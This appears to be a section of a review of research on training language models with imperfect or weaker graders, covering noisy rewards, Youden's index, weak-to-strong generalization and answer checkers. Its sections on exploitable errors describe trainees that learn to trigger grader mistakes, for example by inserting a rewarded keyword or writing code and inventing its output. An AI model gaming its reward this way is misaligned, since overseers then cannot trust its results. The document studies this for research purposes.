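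$$G(t)=G_\infty+(G_0-G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},\qquad G_\infty=\frac{b}{k}$$

Each round of training therefore closes the same fraction of the remaining distance between the gap and its limit, *G*<sub>∞</sub>. If the gap starts at 100 units, its limit is zero and each round closes a quarter of the distance, the gap falls to 75, then 56, then 42. Learning slows because the gap that drives it is shrinking. The limit can be above zero, in which case improvement stops while the selected answers are still better than the ordinary ones. The equations also imply that a model has more to gain if its selected answers start further ahead of its ordinary ones.

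Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on mathematics problems, and the fit for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was close (*R*² above 0.9). This is fairly weak support for the explanation, because an exponential curve fits most quantities that fall quickly at first and then level off. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their equations describe the process without deriving it from how neural networks learn. Their selection procedure picks the answer with the lowest uncertainty per token among those the model graded well, so the selected answers would usually have lower uncertainty even if the grades were random. However, Phi-4-mini's accuracy did rise from 30% to 45% on the harder of the two problem sets it trained on.

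### Does training improve the judge?

Self-improvement might last longer if a model became a better judge as it became better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. One version of each model received reward for solving problems, and the other only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right. In the smallest model, training to solve problems did little for its ability to check its own solutions. Chen and colleagues then had all the models judge solutions by a different model, and compared how well the two versions solved problems on six benchmarks:

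| Model size | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems left judging almost unchanged in the smallest of the three models, made it worse in the middle one, and improved it in the largest nearly as much as training to judge did. So the finding that judging doesn't improve along with solving is weakest in the largest model, and Chen and colleagues didn't test any above 7 billion parameters.

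More surprisingly, the last two columns show that models trained only to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They also used far fewer tokens, about a quarter as many for the 7-billion-parameter model. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a partial solution containing mistakes, the model trained to judge was better at noticing and recovering from them. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best average, 40.3%.

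Learning to judge answers can therefore make a model better at producing them. But this doesn't show that a weaker model could have supplied the training signal, because Chen and colleagues used an answer key to decide which verdicts to reward.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much is lost when a model trains on its own grades instead of grades from an answer key. The puzzles it uses are set on an island where every inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. The solver has to work out who is who from what the inhabitants say, which gets harder as the number of inhabitants grows. Google's Gemma 3 models made several attempts at each puzzle, graded each attempt several times, and were trained to prefer the attempts they had accepted over those they had rejected. For comparison, Qi and colleagues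 repeated the training with grades from the answer key.

The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. When trained on its own grades, the 1-billion-parameter model got worse in three of four settings, and in the best setting its score rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, compared with 12.5% when the grades came from the answer key. Its own grades were too unreliable to learn from. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7% with its own grades and to 46.6% with the answer key, so its own grades produced about 62% of the improvement that perfect grades did.

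This share fell when the puzzles got harder. Qi and colleagues took the 4-billion-parameter model that had reached 40.7% and trained it further on puzzles with four or five people. Training with its own grades raised its score by 4.1 points, to 44.8%, while training with the answer key raised it by 12.6, to 53.3%, so self-grading provided about a third of the available improvement. On test puzzles with six to eight people, the self-graded model reached 20.6% and the one trained with the key reached 29.8%. They conclude that a model of this size struggles to give itself the signals it would need to master the hardest puzzles. That conclusion is an inference from the trend, because the training puzzles in these experiments had at most five people.

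The 12-billion-parameter model came much closer to the score it reached with the answer key. When it could also criticise and revise its attempts, it reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with the key. But self-grading mostly made models more consistent, since it hardly changed the share of puzzles they could solve at least once in 32 attempts.

### When a different model does the grading

In most of these experiments, models graded their own attempts. The argument for weaker graders is about two different models, so testing it requires varying the grader's ability and the generator's ability separately. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification* by having each of 15 models grade the work of all 15. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

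The problems came from 12 benchmarks. Of these, 2,347 were mathematics problems, 1,196 were college-level exam questions from many subjects, and 901 tested reasoning about logic, short passages and science. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and Zhou and colleagues chose eight of these attempts for grading, four correct and four wrong where possible. The judge saw the problem and the attempt, but not the right answer. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

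Zhou and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted correct attempts (its true positive rate) and how often it rejected wrong ones (one minus its false positive rate). The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for a judge that guesses at random.

#### Harder problems

Zhou and colleagues rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. In all three subject areas, judges accepted a larger share of correct attempts at easy problems than at hard ones. Difficulty had no clear effect on how often judges rejected wrong attempts.

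The judges' written reasoning suggests one cause. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were judging. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and the judge then rejects a correct attempt because the two answers differ. This is a problem for the argument that judging takes less ability than producing, because a judge that works this way relies on its ability to produce answers. A weaker judge will therefore tend to reject correct work on problems that the generator can solve and it can't.

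Two models that reason at length before answering showed the same pattern for correct attempts. Unlike the other models, they were also better at rejecting wrong attempts on easier problems.

#### Stronger generators

The generator's strength mattered most when judges graded wrong attempts. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. Judges accepted most correct attempts from any model, and slightly more from strong ones, but they caught far fewer of the strong models' mistakes. On mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and more capable model. A later survey quotes this drop, but it comes from one judge and two generators and isn't an average. Nearly all the other judges also caught fewer mistakes by stronger generators,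 in all three subject areas.

The solutions help explain this. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, which gave the judge an easy reason to reject their work. Strong generators made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned correctly from it, so the whole solution looked sound. Errors in the answer keys may also account for part of the decline, because when the key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution counts as a mistake the judge failed to catch.

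An example shows how much this changes what a filter can do. Suppose that 30 of a generator's 100 attempts are correct and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is 27. If it rejects 68% of the 70 wrong attempts, it accepts about 22 of them, and 27 of the 49 accepted attempts are correct:

$$\frac{0.30\times0.90}{0.30\times0.90+0.70\times0.32}\approx 55\%$$

If it rejects only 17% of the wrong attempts, it accepts about 58 of them, and the accuracy of what it accepts is

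$$\frac{0.30\times0.90}{0.30\times0.90+0.70\times0.83}\approx 32\%$$

The gap is 25 points in the first case and 2 in the second, although the judge recognises correct work equally well in both. The judge's Youden's index falls from 0.58 to 0.07.

The example keeps the share of correct attempts at 30% only for illustration; a stronger generator would normally be right more often. If 70% of its attempts were correct, about 72% of the accepted ones would be. That is higher than the 55% from the weaker generator, but the judge still adds only about 2 points to the generator's own 70%.

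#### Stronger graders

On average across all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, and the relationship was nearly linear. But the results differed greatly between easy and hard problems.

On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, more capable judges were reliably more accurate. On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, the judge's capability made little difference. In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose slightly among the weakest judges and was about 65% for all the rest. In the other two areas it was flat, and on the hard reasoning questions it was below 50%. A judge below 50% accepts a larger share of the wrong attempts than of the correct ones, so filtering with it makes the results worse.

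On easy problems, which the models solved 80% to 90% of the time, judging improved steadily with ability until a judge could solve about 90% of the problems itself. Above that point, judges with almost the same solving ability differed widely in how well they judged. A developer choosing between strong models therefore has to test them as judges, because their scores at solving problems won't show which judges best.

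Zhou and colleagues also ran Song's test, using the judges as filters. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering improved fairly weak generators the most and strong generators much less. On one group of moderately easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B before filtering and only 2.5 points more accurate afterward.

They then compared GPT-4o with a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o was clearly the better filter on medium-difficulty problems when the generator was weak or middling. Its advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and whenever the generator was strong. The two judges performed similarly in these cases because neither helped much, so the smaller gap doesn't favour weak graders. Filtering with either judge raised accuracy by at most 10 points on very easy and very hard problems, and by at most about 10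 points with the strongest of the three generators.

The earlier experiments in *Mind the Gap* had similar results. When Song and colleagues paired models within the Llama-2 family and within the Qwen-2 family, the gap grew with the size of the grader and shrank with the size of the generator. The gap was sometimes positive when a small model graded a larger one.

All 15 models in Zhou and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger generators and graders now exist, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The dependence on the generator is more likely to last, since it appeared with nearly every grader and with the two models that reason at length.

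The generation-verification gap therefore depends on the combination of task, generator and grader, rather than on the grader or the subject alone, and changing any one of the three can make it disappear. Training changes the generator, so if a model's mistakes become harder to spot as it improves, a grader that filtered its early attempts well may add very little by the end. Zhou and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared different models rather than one model at successive stages of training.

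## How imperfect grades turn into learning

A filter uses each grade once, to keep or discard an attempt, while training uses grades to change the trainee thousands of times, so small advantages and small errors can both build up. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a grader's random mistakes only slow learning down or also change its final outcome.

### The average advantage of a correct attempt

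Suppose a trainee makes many attempts at one task, and a share *s* of them are correct. The grader accepts a correct attempt with probability TPR (its true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (its false positive rate). It gives a reward of 1 to the attempts it accepts and 0 to the rest. Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is the difference between the two rates:

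$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. A grader that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin has a *J* of 0, and one that accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones has a negative *J*.

The mean reward *q* is the share of all attempts that the grader accepts:

$$q=s\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-s)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{FPR}+sJ$$

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is *σ* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. A correct attempt earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so their average advantages are

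$$\bar A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-s)J}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{sJ}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the main result:

$$\bar A_{\text{correct}}-\bar A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The standard deviation is never negative, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction of training. If *J* is positive, training makes correct attempts more common. If it is zero, the average update is zero and the trainee only drifts randomly. If it is negative, wrong attempts become more common until they dominate.

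Rad and colleagues also derive how fast this happens. Writing *p* for the share of wrong attempts and *η* for the learning rate, they get

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The last two factors are tiny when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. With a perfect grader, a trainee that solves a task 2% of the time improves about 45 times more slowly than one that solves it half the time.

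A judge's balanced accuracy equals (1 + *J*)/2, so the judges that scored below 50% on hard reasoning questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues had a negative *J* on those questions. By this result, their grades would make a trainee worse at them.

### When most rewards go to wrong attempts

Suppose 2% of a trainee's attempts are correct, and the grader accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 160 of the 200 correct ones and 2,940 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so only about 5% of the rewarded attempts are correct.

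*J* is still 0.5. The grader accepts 31% of all attempts, so *σ* is 0.46, and the advantage is +1.49 for an accepted attempt and −0.67 for a rejected one. The average advantage is +1.06 for correct attempts and −0.02 for wrong ones. Most of the rewards go to wrong attempts, but so do nearly all of the penalties, and the two almost cancel.

The mistakes slow training a lot, though. Rad and colleagues suggest that training with a grader whose *J* is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. In this example the initial slowdown is greater, because false positives also increase *σ*. A perfect grader would have a *σ* of 0.14 and a *J*/*σ* of 7.1, compared with a *J*/*σ* of 1.1 here.

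For the same reason, false positives do more damage than false negatives on hard tasks. A strict grader that accepts half of the correct attempts and no wrong ones has the same *J*, 0.5, as a lenient grader that accepts every correct attempt and half of the wrong ones. But if 2% of attempts are correct, *J*/*σ* is 5.0 for the strict grader and 1.0 for the lenient one.

### What the result assumes

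The derivation assumes that an attempt's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is correct. It also assumes small updates and enough attempts for the averages to be reliable, but real groups are small. With a 2% success rate, only about 15% of groups of eight contain any correct attempt. In the rest, the grades can only shift the trainee from some wrong attempts toward other wrong ones.

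The result also applies only to one task at one moment. A grader can have a positive *J* on average but a negative one on the hardest tasks, and its *J* can change as the trainee changes. The prediction that a noisy grader leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one holds only if training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues find that training settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. A noisier grader weakens the effect of the rewards, so final accuracy is lower however long training lasts.

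Finally, training can't reinforce a behaviour that the trainee never samples. If *s* is exactly zero, it stays at zero, even with a perfect grader. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice a correct attempt has to turn up within the training budget. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training sharpens reasoning the trainee already has but can't reliably teach it new reasoning. However, their analysis treats each task separately, so it leaves out the possibility that practice on easier tasks leads to the first correct attempts at harder ones.

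### Experiments with random errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and corrupted the verdicts of the test suites at random. The untrained model solved about 13% of new problems on the first try. After two passes through the training data, its accuracy was as follows:

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
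| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, and at a *J* of 0.3, false positives harmed learning more than false negatives did. But training stopped while the noisy runs were still far behind the clean one. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction but leaves open whether all graders with a positive *J* lead to the same final result.

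Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested a harsher kind of noise on mathematics. They reversed the reward for every attempt at a random 40% of the questions, so the trainee earned reward on those questions only for wrong answers. Averaged over all questions, *J* was 0.2. Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and still peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half of the questions, which makes *J* zero, training failed.

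A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0% on MATH-500 under the same treatment when the grades on only 30% of the questions were reversed. *J* was then 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama's weaker reasoning, and they limit their claim about robustness to models that already reason well. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. *J* describes only the grader, so it can't predict how different models will respond to the same grades.

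How the errors are spread also matters. Lv and colleagues expected that reversing the rewards of individual attempts would do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report a later study in which reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. They also cite experiments with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting, in which random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. It is therefore fair to say that random errors only slow learning when training is long and has no such penalty, but they may leave a developer on a limited budget with a much worse model.

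### Errors that the trainee can learn to trigger

In the example with 2% correct attempts, every wrong attempt had the same 30% chance of acceptance. Now let 1% of all attempts be wrong ones of a kind that the grader always accepts, for instance because they share a turn of phrase that the grader mistakes for rigour. The overall false positive rate rises only from 30% to 30.7%, and *J* falls from 0.50 to 0.49. But the average advantages now look like this:

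| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Share accepted | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 80% | +1.04 |
| Wrong, always accepted | 1% | 100% | +1.47 |
| Other wrong | 97% | 30% | −0.04 |

Correct attempts still become more common at first, but attempts that exploit the grader are accepted more often. In a simple model, each kind of attempt grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its acceptance rate is above or below the average. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection, and Rad and colleagues derive it for one version of GRPO. Under this model, accuracy climbs from 2% to about 23%, then falls towards zero as attempts that exploit the grader take over.

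*J* falls to zero just as accuracy peaks. By then 55% of attempts exploit the error, which has raised the false positive rate to 80%, equal to the true positive rate. The sign of *J* still shows at every moment whether accuracy is rising or falling, but its value before training did not predict its value later. A developer who measured *J* at the start and stopped watching once accuracy had risen tenfold would have missed the problem. Plain GRPO also changes common kinds of attempts faster than rare ones, so correct work could stay ahead of the exploit for longer.

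Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors in a setting where they could check every answer. Their trainees learned to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers. The grader was perfect except for one error that the researchers had built in, and each trainee had 500 training steps. The table shows how often two of the models then answered new questions correctly on a single try:

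| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
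| Accepts anything containing a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

One exploitable error thus reduced the model's score from 85.6% to 0.6%, far below the untrained model's score. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random reduced the same model's score by only 3.4 points.

Both keywords earned full reward but had very different effects. Egashira and colleagues found that the models did more than insert the rewarded word into their usual answer. With the polite word, they mostly did the arithmetic correctly afterward. Improvement stopped because nearly every attempt earned the reward, leaving no difference between attempts to learn from. With the programming word, the models wrote code for the sum and then made up its output. Rewarding the word reinforced this habit, which produced wrong answers, and the models lost the arithmetic skill they had started with.

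To find out when this happens, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and used the true answers to compare the accuracy of attempts containing it with that of other attempts at the same question. Rewarding common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while rewarding phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers usually disappeared before they did any harm. For example, two phrases were almost equally associated with wrong answers, but one appeared in 12.8% of attempts and the other in 5.9%. Rewarding the more common one left the model with 2% accuracy, while rewarding the rarer one left it with 89%.

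In the worked example, the exploit won although it was rarer than correct work. The grader there rejected a fifth of the correct attempts, whereas Egashira's grader accepted all of them. An exploit could therefore earn at most the same reward as a correct answer, and whichever was more common at the start could win. Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. When the programming word earned the reward only half the time, making correct answers more reliable, training went almost as well as with a perfect grader. A grader's false negatives may therefore matter most when it also has an exploitable weakness, because they make correct work the less reliable way to earn the reward.

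A grader's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted approximately right answers and halved its accepted range, so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all too high or all too low. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced worse models, probably because it pushed all answers in one direction.

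Even a very high rate of false negatives did less harm. One grader rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct work. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and it also improved.

These results all come from one simple arithmetic task with errors that the researchers had planted. The pattern was the same with three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the programming word did no harm to a small instruction-tuned model, because the model never produced it and training therefore had nothing to reinforce. For the same reason, a trainee can't learn a skill it never shows.

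### Errors tied to particular tasks

Some grading errors are consistent but limited to particular questions. If an answer key gives 12 for a question whose answer is 15, the grader makes the same mistake every time it grades that question, but an agent can't exploit the mistake on other questions.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that real grading errors are usually of this kind. They object that Lv's random reversals poorly model a rule-based grader, which always gives the same answer the same verdict. To imitate real errors, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys in which some or all of the entries were the model's own wrong answers. The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5% when a tenth of the key was wrong to 9.8% when all of it was.

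The harm came gradually, without the collapse that exploitable errors can cause. On a question with a wrong answer key, *J* is negative because the grader rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so a model trained only on such questions should get steadily worse. It did get worse at solving problems within several attempts, but it still beat the untrained model on a single attempt. The theory describes the questions in the training data, while a test on new questions also measures skills that carry over from training, such as putting the answer in the expected format.

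Gupta and Joshi's survey also finds that errors tied to particular inputs either gradually reduce accuracy or stay contained. They conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, and that many apparent contradictions between studies disappear once the type of error is known. The survey covers 58 studies, but the evidence is narrower than that number suggests. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none trained agents on long tasks.

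### How a trainee can surpass its supervisor

A trainee can become better than its grader partly by averaging out the grader's errors. Suppose the grader that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones sees one attempt of each kind. It will accept only the correct one 56% of the time, accept only the wrong one 6% of the time, and give both the same grade the rest of the time. A single comparison is weak evidence, but out of 25 attempts of each kind, the grader will accept about 20 correct ones and 7 or 8 wrong ones, and it will almost never accept more wrong ones than correct ones. Training adds up many grades, so the trainee can learn a rule that is much more reliable than any single grade.

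Averaging grades removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge consistently marks a false theorem as true, collecting more grades won't correct the error. The more consistent a weak judge's errors are, the less the agent it trains can gain from averaging.

A trainee can also draw on what it already knows. Pre-training gives a large model many skills that it doesn't reliably use, and a weak supervisor may only have to indicate which of them is wanted. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on these imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the distance between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels this recovered:

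$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{large model on weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model on correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. The share rose to nearly 80% on those tasks when a term added to the training objective encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident predictions over conflicting labels. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

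This was an important early demonstration that a model can outperform the model that supervises it. It isn't direct evidence about weak graders, because the large model learned from labels rather than from grades on its own attempts, so it had no chance to search for its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might become very good at imitating the errors of weak supervisors.

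Another approach was to supervise only easy tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun, Longhui Yu and colleagues trained graders on the easier levels of a set of competition problems and used them to score solutions to the harder levels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with these grades reached 34.0% on MATH-500, with no human supervision on the hard problems. That score is low by current standards, but the experiment is closer to the argument about weaker graders because it used the grades in reinforcement learning. It suggests that graders can judge harder problems than those they were trained on, at least within one subject.

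Later results show more limits to learning from imperfect grades. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer key came from the model itself, and training didn't average out the errors because the model already tended to make them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of code generation in which training with a 4-billion-parameter judge stalled at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge. In another study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trainee worse than it started, and judges with at least 92% improved it, though these thresholds are specific to that experiment.

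### Do the gains come from the grades?

Some models improve even when the grades are meaningless. Gupta and Joshi describe how Shao and colleagues started the dispute by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer math competition.

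Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so according to the theory they should teach nothing. There are at least three explanations for why they did:

- **Clipping.** Training limits how far an update can shift a token's probability, relative to what it was before. A token with a probability of 1% reaches a limit of 20% growth as soon as it passes 1.2%, but a token that is already at 90% can never reach it. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, and Shao and colleagues argue that in Qwen's case this included a useful style of reasoning that resembles code.
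- **Contamination.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** A third group of researchers finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains. They also observe gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and think the strength of the model matters more.

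Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that meaningless rewards help only where a model is already well suited to the task, and that contamination alone doesn't explain the pattern. Such rewards didn't help Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics or either of the models tested on difficult logic problems. Correct rewards gave the largest gains in every setting.

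The dispute weakens the case that Lv's trainee is robust to noisy grades. In the same study, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. It peaked at 70.2% on MATH-500, less than two points below the run with grades reversed on 40% of the questions. Its accuracy later fell as it kept reasoning until it ran out of space. Since the model could get from 5% to 70% without being told which answers were right, reaching 72% with noisy grades is little evidence of how much it learned from them.

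Zhu and Kang found another flaw in the earlier evidence. Shao and colleagues had also trained a model on an answer key that was supposed to be entirely wrong, and it came within 5% of the result for correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key and found that 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were right, often counted as wrong because they were written differently from the reference answer. A model trained on the key without those answers did 9% worse on MATH-500 than one trained on a correct key, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

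*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models still generalized to new problems after training on almost completely corrupted answers. Llama models also learned to earn high rewards on the corrupted data, but they did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers. So whether a model benefits from bad grades seems to depend heavily on what it could do before training.

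Before crediting a weak grader with a trainee's improvement, researchers need to compare training on its grades with training on rewards that carry no information about correctness. In Zhu and Kang's results for one model, scores on mathematics benchmarks were roughly 3 to 9 points higher after training with a correct answer key than after training with a reward for format alone.

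## Mathematics and code

The argument that a weaker grader can train a stronger agent is strongest in mathematics and programming. A sum has one right value, a program either returns the expected output or doesn't, and a computer can usually check an attempt within seconds. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewards for correct final answers raised language models' results from poor to near-perfect within a year on mathematics contests such as the American AIME.

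Each kind of check certifies something narrower than what people usually want from a solution:

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | The answer equals the one in the key | Whether the reasoning is valid and the key is right |
| A judge reading a written proof | The judge found no serious flaw | Whether the proof has one |
| A proof checker such as Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement expresses the intended problem |
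| A test suite | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs, and how good the code is |

Only the written proof requires a model to judge the work while grading it.

### Final answers

A rule checker tests whether the final answer, which the trainee has to put in a marked box, equals the answer in the key. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared such a checker with a judge on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The rule checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones.

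In one case, the rule checker rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the equal fraction 448/15,625. In another, the model was asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. It miscopied the problem and then printed empty answer boxes over and over, and the judge accepted the response.

Cai and colleagues give the errors as 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% of all 500 answers. The usual error rates are higher, because they divide by the number of correct answers or the number of wrong ones. At least 168 answers were wrong, so at most 332 were correct. The rule checker therefore rejected at least 16% of the correct answers, and the judge rejected at least 24%. Similarly, at most 419 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those. If *C* is the number of correct answers, the judge's Youden's index is

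$$J=1-\frac{81}{C}-\frac{168}{500-C}$$

This can't exceed 0.04 for any value of *C*, so the judge did hardly better than chance on these answers. At the value of *C* most favourable to the judge, about 205, the rule checker's index was 0.75.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule checker has the answer key. Cai and colleagues describe their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as seeing only the problem and the solution. But the argument that a weaker grader can train a stronger agent depends on a judge that can work without a key.

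They also trained four models with each kind of grade. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trainee | Untrained | Trained with rule checker | Trained with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

Every model did worse when trained on the judge's grades than on the rule checker's, and Llama ended up worse than it started. The last row comes closest to testing the argument, because a small judge graded a much larger model. That model gained 4.4 points with the judge and 15.9 with the rule checker. The judge's grades may explain little of the 4.4-point gain, since random rewards can also improve this model.

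A developer could combine the two graders by letting the judge reconsider answers that the rule checker rejected. Cai and colleagues tried this, and three of the four trainees did slightly worse than with the rule checker alone, probably because the judge accepted some wrong answers along with the correct ones, while the rule checker had accepted no wrong answers. When Cai and colleagues also used the judge's decisions to estimate how often the rule checker rejected correct answers, and adjusted the training updates for that rate, all four trainees did better than with the rule checker alone. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which letting a judge of the same size reconsider rejected answers raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points without such an adjustment, so the effect seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

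The survey by Gupta and Joshi confirms that rule checkers fail mainly by rejecting correct work. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those were rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Small differences in settings also have a large effect, with four configurations of widely used checkers accepting between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key.

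These mistakes reduce how much the trainee learns but don't reward it for being wrong. In one study in the survey, a model trained with a rule checker reached 51.8%, and correcting the false rejections raised this to 54.5%. Rule checkers do occasionally accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. A trainee would gain little from exploiting this, because it would first have to find almost the right answer.

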